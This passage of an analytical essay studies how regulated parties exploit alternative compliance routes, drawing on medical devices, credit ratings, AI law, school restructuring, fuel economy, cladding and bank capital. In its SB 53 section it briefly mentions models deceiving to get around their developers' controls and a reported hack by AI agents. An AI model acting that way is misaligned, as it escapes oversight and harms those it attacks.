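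Most AI medical devices on the US market have come through 510(k) too. In a 2023 analysis, Urs Muehlematter and colleagues found that more than a third of the AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021 descended from devices without AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chains of predicates, especially in radiology. This could matter if, for example, a program that outlines organs on a scan is the predicate for one that decides which scans a doctor reads first. A mistake by the first program might waste a minute of the doctor's time, but one by the second might delay a patient's treatment. Muehlematter and colleagues considered the changes in task a safety concern, but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

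### Shopping for a credit rating

A rule that accepts the verdict of any approved certifier has one branch for each certifier, even when all of them are supposed to apply the same standard. Credit ratings are the best-studied example. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the issuer is to repay it. US regulators long relied on these grades, for instance to limit which bonds certain institutions could hold. The issuer chose the agency and paid for the rating.

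Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) wanted to explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the financial crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and until recently upgrades had been more common than downgrades. In their model, every agency is honest and its ratings are correct on average. The published ratings are biased because issuers can obtain several and publish only the best.

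In a simplified model, each rating is q + ε, where q is the bond's true quality and ε is an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher of two ratings exceeds q by an average of σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ, and the highest of three exceeds it by an average of about 0.85σ.

For a simple bond, σ is small because the agencies nearly agree. For a complex one, such as a security backed by thousands of mortgages, σ can be large. Suppose each extra grade is worth $100,000 to the issuer and a second rating costs $30,000. If σ is 0.2 grades, the second rating raises the published grade by 0.11 on average, which is worth about $11,000, so the issuer doesn't buy it. If σ is a full grade, the gain is worth about $56,000, so the issuer buys it. On this account, the inflation began when assets became more complex, without any agency becoming less honest. More competition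 between agencies would make the inflation worse, since the issuer would have more ratings to choose from.

The same errors can get a bond past a legal minimum grade. Suppose a bond's true quality is one σ below the minimum grade that an insurer may hold. One agency would wrongly pass it 16% of the time, while the chance that at least one agency would pass it is 40% with three agencies and 58% with five. Investors who know that issuers shop for ratings can mark down the ratings they see, but a rule that accepts any approved rating doesn't allow this correction.

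Evidence from real ratings is mixed. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz reported in 2009 that structured securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Shopping would produce this pattern if issuers had withheld worse ratings from other agencies. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang found nearly the opposite in 2013 for collateralized debt obligations (securities backed by pools of other debt). Pieces with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than pieces with a top rating from only one of the two.

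Griffin and colleagues concluded that shopping alone couldn't explain their results. Agencies had raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which the researchers called catering. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, a rule that required two ratings would reduce the bias, because the issuer could no longer hide the worse one. Such a rule would help much less if both agencies were catering.

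For ordinary corporate bonds, a 2012 study by Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann found no support for ratings shopping. This fits the model, since agencies have less to disagree about when a bond is simple. The study found instead that issuers seek a third rating mainly for regulatory reasons. Under common rules, the lower rating counts when a bond has two, and the middle one counts when it has three. The middle of three ratings is never below the lower of the first two, so a third rating can help an issuer just short of the grade that regulated investors need, and the issuer risks only the fee.

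### Alternative compliance in the EU

Several AI laws and codes now contain equivalence clauses or let developers choose their evaluators.

| Provision | Branches | Who chooses | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Follow an approved code; meet a European standard; show other adequate means | The developer | The European Commission |
| Code of Practice, security | Use the listed measures; use others that achieve the same objectives | The developer | The developer, which must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office |
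| Code of Practice, outside evaluation | Appoint independent evaluators; show that the model is similar to a safe one; search for evaluators and fail | The developer, within limits | The developer, which must report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | Report under state law; follow a designated federal rule | The developer, once a designation exists | A state office, which decides whether the federal rule is equivalent |

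Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale damage. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a developer may rely on an approved code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. A developer that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Developers that use neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

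The drafting contains a small logical slip. Developers must show alternative means of compliance if they do not follow a code "or" do not comply with a standard, so read literally, only a developer who did both would be exempt. The drafters can't have meant that, because the same paragraph lets developers rely on a code alone. The duty should be read as applying only to developers who do neither.

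The third branch has no detailed test for adequacy, which gives the Commission a lot of discretion. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and the comparison is with the obligations in the article, not with whatever the Commission last accepted. The wording therefore doesn't allow a chain like the one behind the ASR. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the code is not a safe harbour.

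Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, which made it an early candidate to use the third branch. Confidentiality rules cover what developers submit under Article 55, so outsiders may not be able to tell which developers have used this branch or what the Commission accepted.

Under the code's security clause, a substitute measure must meet the objective of the listed measure it replaces. The objective of e-mail filtering, for example, is to reduce the risk of social engineering, in which attackers trick staff into giving them information or access. This objective is easy to meet by itself, since even a short training course would reduce the risk a little. But the developer's security as a whole must also withstand the kinds of attacker named in its security goal. That requirement sets a minimum whichever measures the developer chooses, although the developer sets the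 goal itself, taking account of what its models can do.

### Similarly safe models and outside evaluators

Developers who sign the code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. One exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos explains this exception with the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller ones at the same time. If the developer can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller ones, repeating all the work for them would add little.

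The code's test for this exception is less strict than the Future of Life Institute suggests in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which describes the exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe". The developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin, and there must be no known difference that could materially increase the risk. Minor gains in capability don't count if they add no material risk. The developer makes these judgments, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and justifies them in its report to the AI Office.

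A reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment. The first option resembles the 1976 date for medical devices, because it admits models that may never have been assessed this way. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped. The 510(k) route had no such general rule for devices whose clearance traced back to failed hip implants.

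The code doesn't specify whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can be the reference for a later model. The better reading is probably that it can't, because a model that had no outside evaluation has not completed the full assessment. A developer might reply that an assessment with permitted omissions is still complete. Even then, the limit on benchmark scores would rule out the exception for a model that is clearly more capable than its reference.

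The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators. It must search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could make the search more likely to fail by offering low pay or an awkward schedule, so the exception resembles a conditional requirement whose condition the optimizer can affect. Requiring a real search makes the exception harder to abuse, but the code sets no minimum pay.

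Developers also choose which evaluators to appoint, so they could in principle shop for favourable ones. The code makes this harder by requiring the report to the AI Office to include any available reports from the outside evaluators involved, whether favourable or not, unless confidentiality prevents it. By contrast, a bond issuer who shopped for ratings could keep the bad ones private.

It is unclear how often developers have used either exception. The AI Office may know much more about this than the public does, because similarly safe models are also exempt from the code's requirement to publish summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The wording allows developers to take these routes, but it is not evidence that anyone has used them to avoid scrutiny.

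### Federal equivalence and paid verifiers in California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Such overlapping duties are a practical reason to let one report satisfy several governments.

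The text on CounselStack lets the Office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If it breaks that rule, it also violates the California law. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying.

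Although the phrase "substantially equivalent" also appears in medical device law, the comparison here is always with the California requirements. If the Office designated one federal rule in 2027 and another in 2030, it would have to compare both with the state law, so small differences couldn't accumulate. The clause also doesn't replace the rest of SB 53. Large developers would still have to send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes these summaries as due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

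The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California, so the Office might learn of an incident later, or not at all, even if the developer complied fully. The Office doesn't appear to have designated any federal rule yet, so there is no precedent for how it would interpret "substantially equivalent".

A federal rule equivalent to California's could also copy its gaps. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the California law: theft of a model's weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. The first two count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's AI agents that year.

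California has also begun to create a market for AI certifiers. Under a law signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations to assess AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria. Developers may pay the verifiers at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The trade group BSA objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers.

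SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier, so there is not yet a requirement they could meet by shopping for one, but that could change. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and for baseline standards set by the state. If the state accepted a favourable report from any designated verifier and let developers withhold the others, developers could shop despite the ban on payment by result, just as issuers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model shop for ratings even though the agencies are honest. Baseline standards would help if they left verifiers less to disagree about.

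## What institutions chose: failing schools, car makers and cladding

The equivalence clauses in AI law are too new for us to know which branches developers will prefer. Three other requirements have longer records: an American law on failing schools, American fuel-economy rules for cars, and English guidance on the outer walls of tall buildings. In each case, many of those who had to comply chose a branch that looked weak, though not always because it was lenient.

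### Five ways to restructure a school

Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American states set yearly targets for test results, which were to rise until every pupil was proficient in 2014. A school that met its targets had made "adequate yearly progress". The Act's penalties applied to schools that received federal money for disadvantaged pupils, which were more than half of all public schools. After four years of missed targets, such a school had to take a "corrective action", such as adopting a new curriculum or hiring an outside adviser. After six years, its school district had to restructure it in at least one of five ways:

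1. Reopen it as a charter school, which is publicly funded but runs independently of the district.
2. Replace all or most of the staff connected with the failure.
3. Contract with an outside organization to run it.
4. Hand it over to the state.
5. Carry out "any other" major restructuring of its governance.

The fifth option required a major change. It resembles an equivalence clause, except that the district didn't have to show that the change was as good as the four listed options.

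Districts made the choice, though states could narrow the options. Maryland, for example, decided that sending in a "turnaround specialist" did not count as an "other" restructuring, according to Jennings, Scott and Kober's *Rethinking 'Restructuring'* (2009). They worked on a five-year study by the Center on Education Policy (CEP), a research and advocacy group in Washington.

The best national figures are in *No Child Left Behind Act* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO randomly sampled 230 of the 920 schools that were implementing restructuring in 2005–06 and surveyed their principals in early 2007. Twelve schools turned out not to belong in the sample, and 74% of the rest replied. The estimates have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points.

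| What the school did | Estimated share of restructuring schools |
|---|---|
| Any other major restructuring | 40% |
| Replaced all or most of the relevant staff | 27% |
| Contracted with an outside organization | 9% |
| Came under state control | 5% |
| Became a charter school | 1% |
| None of the five | About 40% |

The 40% of schools that made "other" changes are separate from the 40% that took none of the five options, because "other" was one of the five. About 60% of schools took at least one option, and about two in three of those used the open-ended "other" option. Only about 20% of all schools relied entirely on the four specific options. The shares for the five options add up to 82%, so some schools took more than one. Since 27% replaced staff, at least about 7% must have both replaced staff and made "other" changes.

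The line between "other" and "none" is unclear. About half of the schools that took none of the five options had tried to improve in some other way, for instance with a new curriculum or after-school teaching. GAO thought some of these efforts might qualify as "other" restructuring and some did not appear to. If all of them qualified, about 60% of schools would have used the "other" option.

The remaining schools, about one in five, apparently did nothing. Some principals didn't know why, while others believed that the district or school board had decided against restructuring. The easiest course was then to ignore the requirement rather than satisfy any branch of it. States were supposed to check that districts complied, and the federal Department of Education was supposed to check the states. The department did not ask states what each school had done, and its monitoring visits had produced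 no findings about restructuring.

CEP found that an even larger share of restructuring schools chose the open-ended option. *NCLB's Ultimate Restructuring Alternatives* (Mathis, 2009), a review of the evidence on all five options, reports that the share was between 86% and 96% in CEP's five states. *NCLB Restructuring Found Ineffectual in California* (Jacobson, 2008) gives California's figure for 2006–07 as 90%. CEP's figures come from particular states and mostly from later years than GAO's, and the two may also have counted borderline changes differently.

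An "other" change could be large or small. Of the schools GAO placed in this group, 44% had split into smaller learning communities and 37% had changed the range of grades they taught. Willow Run Middle School in Michigan planned for a year, rehired only the teachers who accepted its new mission, and changed its curriculum and timetable. But Michigan also let schools meet the requirement by hiring a state-trained coach. In *Easy Way Out*, an article in Education Next, the policy analyst Sara Mead points out that hiring a coach sounds much like the milder corrective actions that had already failed to rescue these schools.

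### Did the stricter options work better?

Few schools recovered. In California, 33 of about 700 restructuring schools (5%) improved enough to leave the process in 2006–07. Gewertz (2009) reports in *Restructuring Under NCLB Found Lacking* that 11 of the 48 schools CEP studied in six states left restructuring.

Schools under the stricter options don't seem to have done better, so this doesn't clearly support the argument about weak branches. CEP compared test results in five states and found that none of the five options was statistically more effective than another at helping schools meet their targets. GAO also found no link between any particular option and success. More than a third of the schools that fully carried out their chosen measures met their targets, compared with 16% of those that carried them out mostly or partly. GAO's tests found no statistically significant relationship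 between how fully schools carried out the measures and whether they met their targets, though the gap might suggest that effort matters more than the choice of option.

Equal results in these comparisons could hide a real benefit from the harshest options if districts kept those options for the worst schools. Very few schools became charters or came under state control, so the surveys could hardly have detected a benefit from either.

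Evidence from outside the Act is not much more encouraging. Mathis describes a 2002 experiment in Philadelphia in which private managers took over more than 45 schools. After four years, the RAND Corporation found no statistically significant advantage over other schools. The political scientist Paul Peterson disputed this and reported that the managers had raised the number of pupils reaching proficiency. An independent reviewer preferred RAND's measure of test scores but considered neither study definitive. Charter schools, on average, showed no clear advantage once researchers allowed for differences between pupils. Ronald Brady's 2003 survey of attempts to turn schools around found no approach that had succeeded more than half the time.

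Replacing staff could also backfire. In 12 of the 17 cases CEP studied, schools had trouble finding new teachers, and many began the year with substitutes. Some schools in Detroit hired younger teachers, who were then among the first to lose their jobs in district layoffs. Restaffing worked best where many people applied and the school had a convincing plan.

So the open-ended option was probably the least demanding branch, but nobody has shown that it was the weakest.

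Some districts also could not use every option on the list. California, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan and Nebraska had ruled out state takeovers, either because state law did not allow them or the state had too few staff. Eleven states had no charter school law, and several others capped the number of charters. In 2006, Maryland's school superintendent tried to take control of 11 Baltimore schools to make them charters or put them under private management, but the legislature passed a bill to stop it. One district official told GAO that the planning period was too short to consider such changes seriously.

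A milder change may also have suited some schools better. A school could miss its targets because only one group of pupils, such as those still learning English, fell short. Extra help for that group might make more sense than replacing the whole staff. Education Next adds that schools spent only one year in corrective action before they had to start planning to restructure, so some had good reason to give their existing reforms more time.

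In 2009, the Department of Education reduced the discretion. Schools that wanted economic stimulus grants had to use one of four models: close, pass to outside management, replace most of the staff, or "transform" through prescribed changes, including to personnel and teaching. A department official told a forum that all four went far beyond the old "other" option, but critics called the transformation model an escape hatch too. Jack Jennings, CEP's president, objected instead that the department was making schools use versions of strategies that had not worked well, and wondered whether it was acting "on a hunch rather than on evidence".

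### Cars that counted as more efficient than they were

American car makers have had to meet corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) standards since the 1970s oil crisis. The government measures the average for all the new cars a company sells in a year, and separately for its light trucks. If a company sells qⱼ vehicles of model j, which travels mⱼ miles on a gallon, its average is

CAFE = Σ qⱼ / Σ (qⱼ/mⱼ)

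From 1990 to 2010 the standard for cars was 27.5 miles per gallon. A company that would otherwise fall short could sell more small cars, install fuel-saving technology, or build flexible-fuel vehicles, which run on petrol or on a blend that is mostly ethanol. The rules credited these vehicles with far better mileage than they achieved. The Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988 introduced the credit to put cars that could use ethanol on the roads, but a company earned it whatever fuel the driver bought.

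A company could also miss the standard and pay a fine, which in the late 1990s was $50 per vehicle for each mile per gallon of the shortfall. Missing the standard is a violation even if the company pays, but a company adding up its costs may treat the fine as one more option.

Car makers chose differently between meeting the fuel economy standard and paying the fine. Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, divides them into three groups. Some beat the standard with the cars they already sold, others regularly paid the fine, and Ford, General Motors and Chrysler just met the standard. Jacobsen suggests that American companies may have avoided violations because they would have lost more from lawsuits and damage to their public image and political goodwill than from the fines. This fits the earlier observation that the weakest branch depends on the optimizer.

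### What use of the credit reveals

In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, Anderson and Sallee (2011) realized that they could use the credit to estimate how much it costs car makers to improve fuel economy, which car makers have little reason to report honestly.

Suppose a company sells 1,000 cars, all of which do 25 miles per gallon, and needs an average of 26. Suppose also that a flexible-fuel version counts as 40 and costs an extra $150 to build (all these figures are invented). The company needs a share s of flexible-fuel cars such that

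(1 − s)/25 + s/40 = 1/26

This gives s = 0.103, or 103 cars. The cost is about $15,400, or roughly $15 for each of the 1,000 cars sold. If every driver buys only petrol, the cars still do 25 miles per gallon.

Suppose better gearboxes could also raise the average by one mile per gallon. If they cost $40 per car sold, the company would build more flexible-fuel cars instead. If they cost $5, it would fit the gearboxes first. Genuine improvements become more expensive as a company uses up the easy ones, so a company that wants to spend as little as possible keeps making them until the next one costs as much as using the credit. Here, the last genuine improvement must cost about $15 per car for each mile per gallon. Researchers can't observe that cost directly, but they can find out what it costs to make a car flexible-fuel.

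The inference holds only if the company was using the credit and could still have used it more. The rules capped the benefit, so genuine improvements might have cost a company at the cap much more than $15. A company that didn't use the credit at all might have had cheaper ways to comply.

Anderson and Sallee applied this method to real car makers and estimated that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost them $9 to $27 per vehicle in recent years. In a 2009 working paper with the same title, they noted that their estimates were well below the fine, by then $55, which earlier researchers had used as a measure of the cost. A lax branch can thus give a regulator useful information, even if it does nothing for the rule's purpose.

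The companies, however, did not use the credit as much as they could have. A simple version of the argument about cheap branches predicts that they would use all of it before spending anything on genuine improvements. Jacobsen offers two explanations. High petrol prices may have led customers to buy efficient cars anyway, so the standard hardly constrained the companies and they had little need for the credit. Or something inside the companies may have kept them from taking the cheap option. For example, managers who design cars might not share in the savings from meeting the standard more cheaply.

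If the standard hardly mattered, the companies were minimizing their costs and the low estimate is right for those years. If they were overlooking a cheap option, they weren't minimizing their costs, and the method would underestimate the cost of the next genuine improvement, which might have been $100 per car while unused credits were available for $15. This second possibility is hard to dismiss because power companies in the Acid Rain Program were slow to use a cheap allowance market.

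They also differ on how much harm the credit did. If customers were already buying efficient cars, an unearned mile per gallon displaced little real improvement. It would have displaced more in the late 1990s, when petrol was cheap and, as Jacobsen found, the standard substantially affected what companies did. Jacobsen estimates that making the standard one mile per gallon stricter reduces petrol use by 3% in the long run, which is roughly the saving the public loses if companies meet such an increase entirely with unearned credit.

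### Class 0 and the outer walls of tall buildings

In 1985, new building regulations for England and Wales replaced most of the old detailed rules with short statements of what a building must achieve. Under one of these, now known as requirement B4, external walls must adequately resist the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. Government guidance called Approved Document B describes ways to meet this requirement. For the outer surfaces of tall buildings, the guidance accepted a rating called Class 0.

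Class 0 was itself disjunctive. A product qualified if it was made entirely of materials that hardly burn, or if its surface passed two small-scale tests. One test heated a sample 225 millimetres square and measured how much heat it gave off. The other held a strip less than a metre long next to a hot panel and measured how far flames spread along it.

Aluminium composite panels show what the second branch could miss. The kind later used on Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, had three millimetres of polyethylene between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium. Polyethylene is a plastic that releases about as much energy when burned as the same weight of petrol. Each square metre of panel held nearly three kilograms of it, equivalent to three or four litres of petrol.

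In a small test, the heat falls on the metal face, which doesn't catch fire and shields the plastic behind it. A larger fire can bend or melt the aluminium and reach the plastic through the joints and cut edges. The plastic then melts, drips and burns, and the flames heat the panels above. A small sample also lacks other features of a real wall that can affect a fire, such as insulation and the air gap behind the panels, where hot gases rise quickly.

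A large-scale test can include all of these. Under the method that became British Standard BS 8414, engineers build a complete section of wall at least eight metres high, with its insulation, fixings and joints, and light a large stack of wood at the bottom. They then check whether high temperatures reach the upper part of the wall too soon.

In June 1999, a fire spread up the outside of Garnock Court, a tower block in Irvine, Scotland, and one person died. A House of Commons committee investigated and published *Potential Risk of Fire Spread in Buildings via External Cladding Systems* later that year. The committee thought cladding should either be entirely non-combustible or have passed a full-scale test. It recommended that the large-scale test replace the existing standards for cladding in the guidance.

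The government instead added the test to the guidance as an alternative. Adding a stricter branch, like strengthening an unused one, changes nothing, so a builder who had been relying on Class 0 could go on doing so. By 2006, the guidance said that external walls should either follow its provisions on surfaces, insulation and cavities or meet the criteria for the large-scale test.

The new large-scale test was harder than Class 0, but it also let builders use combustible insulation on tall buildings, which the other route did not allow, as long as the whole wall performed well.

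In 2002, as European countries were adopting common fire classes, the guidance added another alternative, allowing the surfaces of tall buildings to meet either Class 0 or European Class B. The two ratings used different tests, and the guidance included a warning that a product in one class did not automatically belong to the other. A manufacturer could still choose whichever rating its product could achieve.

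### Who chose the panels, and what followed

On each project, the client, designers and contractors chose the cladding, and a building control body checked their plans. Many project teams chose the same kind of panel as the Grenfell team. After the fire, the government identified more than 400 high-rise buildings in England with unsafe aluminium composite cladding. It also commissioned large-scale tests, in which panels with a plain polyethylene core failed even when the insulation behind them was non-combustible mineral wool. If the committee's advice had become the rule, those combinations could not have passed.

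The designers of Grenfell Tower's refurbishment, completed in 2016, first proposed zinc cladding. The project team switched to aluminium composite panels, largely to save money. On June 14, 2017, a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen reached the cladding and spread up and around the building, killing 72 people. The public inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) identified the panels' polyethylene cores as the main reason the flames spread so fast. It also concluded that the walls did not comply with requirement B4, because they promoted the spread of fire instead of resisting it.

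The wall probably satisfied neither branch of the guidance, so the deaths were probably not a simple result of builders taking the weakest branch. Most of the insulation was a combustible foam, so the wall did not qualify under the ordinary provisions even if its panels had a Class 0 surface, and nobody had put the wall as built through the large-scale test. Class 0 made the panels look acceptable, but a careful check against the guidance should still have stopped the design.

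The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) attributes the choice of combustible materials to a series of errors by incompetent organizations and individuals. The architect, main contractor, cladding contractor and fire engineer each failed to understand their responsibilities or assumed that someone else was dealing with fire safety, and the council's building control department didn't catch the mistakes. The team preferred these panels to zinc because they were cheaper, but its belief that they were safe owed more to incompetence than to cost. This is not much like an optimizer comparing branches and deliberately choosing the easiest one to satisfy.

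The Inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2005 showing that they burned dangerously when folded into cassettes, shallow trays that hang on rails. The Grenfell panels were cassettes. Arconic concealed the extent of the danger from the market. The body that certified the panels never received the test results, and in 2008 it certified that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface.

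The stricter branch, a large-scale test, was open to deception too. Celotex, which made most of the building's insulation, passed such a test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it left out of its description of the wall. Kingspan, which made a smaller share, had used a test of one particular wall to sell its product for tall buildings in general. Removing Class 0 would not have been enough by itself, because builders were also relying on false or irrelevant claims about the large-scale test.

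Government officials knew of fire risks that the guidance did not reflect. In 2001, a large-scale test for the government included panels with a plain polyethylene core, which burned violently. The government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The Inquiry counted this among many missed opportunities over the quarter-century before the fire. It criticized the officials responsible for the guidance and found that by 2016 the department was well aware of the risks from combustible cladding but had failed to act.

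The Inquiry found that much of the industry treated the guidance as a definitive statement of the law, which made the weaknesses in the guidance more harmful. The legal duty was always to build walls that adequately resisted the spread of fire. Under the Building Act 1984, following the guidance counts in a builder's favour but does not prove compliance with the regulations. The Inquiry recommended that each section of the guidance carry a clear warning that following it will not necessarily satisfy the legal requirement.

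Requirement B4 set a legal minimum whichever branch of the guidance a builder used, but in practice it gave little protection. People checked certificates instead, because "adequately resist" is hard to check on a drawing, whereas a certificate that mentions Class 0 takes a minute to read.

Since December 2018, regulations for England have required nearly all the materials in the external walls of new blocks of flats more than 18 metres tall to be in European Class A2 or A1, the two least combustible classes. The same rule covers some other buildings where people sleep, such as hospitals, and the government added hotels in 2022. That year it also banned panels with a plain polyethylene core from new buildings of any height. In March 2025, it removed Class 0 from the guidance, 25 years after the committee's advice.

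The 2018 rule is stricter than the committee's proposal, which would have accepted a combustible wall that passed the large-scale test. The tallest new homes can no longer use that route. In the government's 2017 tests, one wall with combustible foam behind panels of limited combustibility passed. The ban excludes such a wall from the tallest new homes, but it also means that their safety no longer depends on whether builders put up the same wall that was tested. The large-scale test remains an alternative for some lower buildings.

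## Designing requirements so that every alternative is adequate

England's 2018 cladding rule excluded dangerous walls, but also some that had done well in a large-scale test. Most repairs to a disjunctive requirement similarly improve the worst outcome that can pass, but reject some good work or make compliance more expensive.

### Removing a branch, or requiring all of them

In the code-release rule, the tests stop 90% of faulty changes and engineers stop 40%. Suppose the tests also block 4% of good changes, because some tests fail at random, and engineers refuse 10%. Suppose too that 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. If the errors are independent, and a programmer turned down by one check may try the other, the possible rules compare as follows.

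| Rule | Faulty changes released (of 100) | Good changes blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or sign-off | 64 | 4 |
| Sign-off only | 60 | 90 |
| Tests only | 10 | 36 |
| Tests and sign-off | 6 | 122 |

Removing the sign-off option prevents 54 faulty releases and blocks 32 more good changes. Requiring both sign-off and the tests prevents only four more faulty releases and blocks another 86 good changes. The added requirement isn't worthwhile for a shopping website, but it may be for a radiotherapy machine.

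Drug regulators face the same problem. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes migraine trials that must show an effect on both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Each of these measures of the drug's effect is called an endpoint. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each endpoint, and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both, so more than a third of such trials would fail even though the drug works. The FDA's answer is to make the trial large enough to have about a 90% chance of success on each endpoint. It does not let sponsors loosen the statistical standard for each endpoint instead, and it urges caution about requiring more than two.

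Milder versions of this remedy have appeared in other settings. Grouped rubric criteria give credit only when every criterion in the group is met, and the repaired synthesis algorithm rejects strategies in which the robot traps its neighbour.

Removing a weak branch can fail when someone needs it. An engineer fixing a security hole that attackers are already using can't wait three hours for the tests, and will probably find a manager who can bypass the release system. That bypass leaves no record, so the team can no longer count how often engineers skip the tests.

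### A common floor

A common floor F turns "A or B" into "(A or B) and F", which is equivalent to "(A and F) or (B and F)". In the earlier notation, where v is the lowest value among the outcomes that satisfy a condition,

v((A or B) and F) ≥ max(v(F), min(v(A), v(B)))

If a requirement can be met by either A or B, we can add a compulsory floor, F, to both. When A is worth 8, B is worth 2 and F is worth 5, every pass is then worth at least 5. A floor worth 1 would guarantee nothing new, because every pass was already worth at least 2. The floor also protects only what it covers, so a compulsory test of the payment code doesn't protect the login page.

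International bank rules contain a floor. A bank must hold capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any, in proportion to its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each loan or other holding by a weight for its riskiness. It can take the weights from a standard list or, if its supervisor approves, calculate many of them with its own models. A good model can describe the bank's borrowers more accurately, but lower weights reduce the capital it must hold, so the bank has a reason to prefer a model that produces them.

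*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) recounts the evidence that led the Basel Committee, the supervisors who write these rules, to distrust the models. In a 2013 exercise, 32 large banking groups assessed the same hypothetical exposures. For 22 of them, the differences would have moved a capital ratio of 10% by no more than one percentage point, but for outliers the shift could reach two points in either direction. A later study found average weights on home loans ranging from 5% to 80%, although part of that spread reflected real differences between borrowers.

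The Committee kept the models and added an output floor:

risk-weighted assets = max(the bank's own calculation, 72.5% of the standard calculation)

In the Committee's example, a bank's own calculation gives 76 and the standard one gives 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank must use that figure. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08, though still less than the 11.2 that the standard calculation would require. The floor limits how far the reported capital ratios of two banks with identical assets and capital can differ. If one reports a ratio of 10% on the standard calculation, the other can report at most 13.8%.

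The floor applies to the total, so a bank can offset a low figure for one type of risk with a high figure for another. This is a small-scale version of the compensation problem with summed rubrics. In the same example, separate floors for credit, market and operational risk would have produced 104.8.

The floor is expensive for some banks. Banks that use models must also run the standard calculation. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimates that the floor will raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by about €500 billion, or 8% on average, by 2033. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the extra capital EU banks would need under the full Basel rules is small for the sector as a whole.

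The floor can also fail if the standard calculation underestimates risk, because 72.5% of an underestimate is even lower. And a bank at the floor gets no credit for careful lending that the standard list doesn't reflect. If the list gives two loans of the same size the same weight, both raise the floor by the same amount, and the bank may prefer the riskier one because it pays more interest.

Lawmakers can also lower the floor without changing the 72.5%. Until the end of 2032, the EU lets banks give certain companies without a credit rating a weight of 65% in the floor calculation, provided the bank's own estimate of the chance of default is no more than 0.5%. The usual weight is 100%, so the floor for such a loan falls from 72.5% of its value to about 47%. This relief could be extended to the end of 2036. It depends on the bank's own estimate, although the floor was supposed to guard against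 such estimates.

By late 2026 most of the Committee's members had adopted the floor, but it was not yet fully in force everywhere. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports that an October 2025 assessment found adoption nearly complete. The EU's floor is 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030. Britain will start phasing in its floor in January 2027 and finish by January 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*.

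The United States proposed a different remedy in March 2026. It would remove most internal models for the largest banks, which would make a general floor largely unnecessary. Banks could still use models for market risk, the risk of losses from trading. Arnal and Lannoo point out that in some of these cases a bank could use the standard figure when it is lower than the model's, if its supervisor approved. The bank would then have to satisfy only the less demanding calculation, whereas requiring the higher figure would make it satisfy both.

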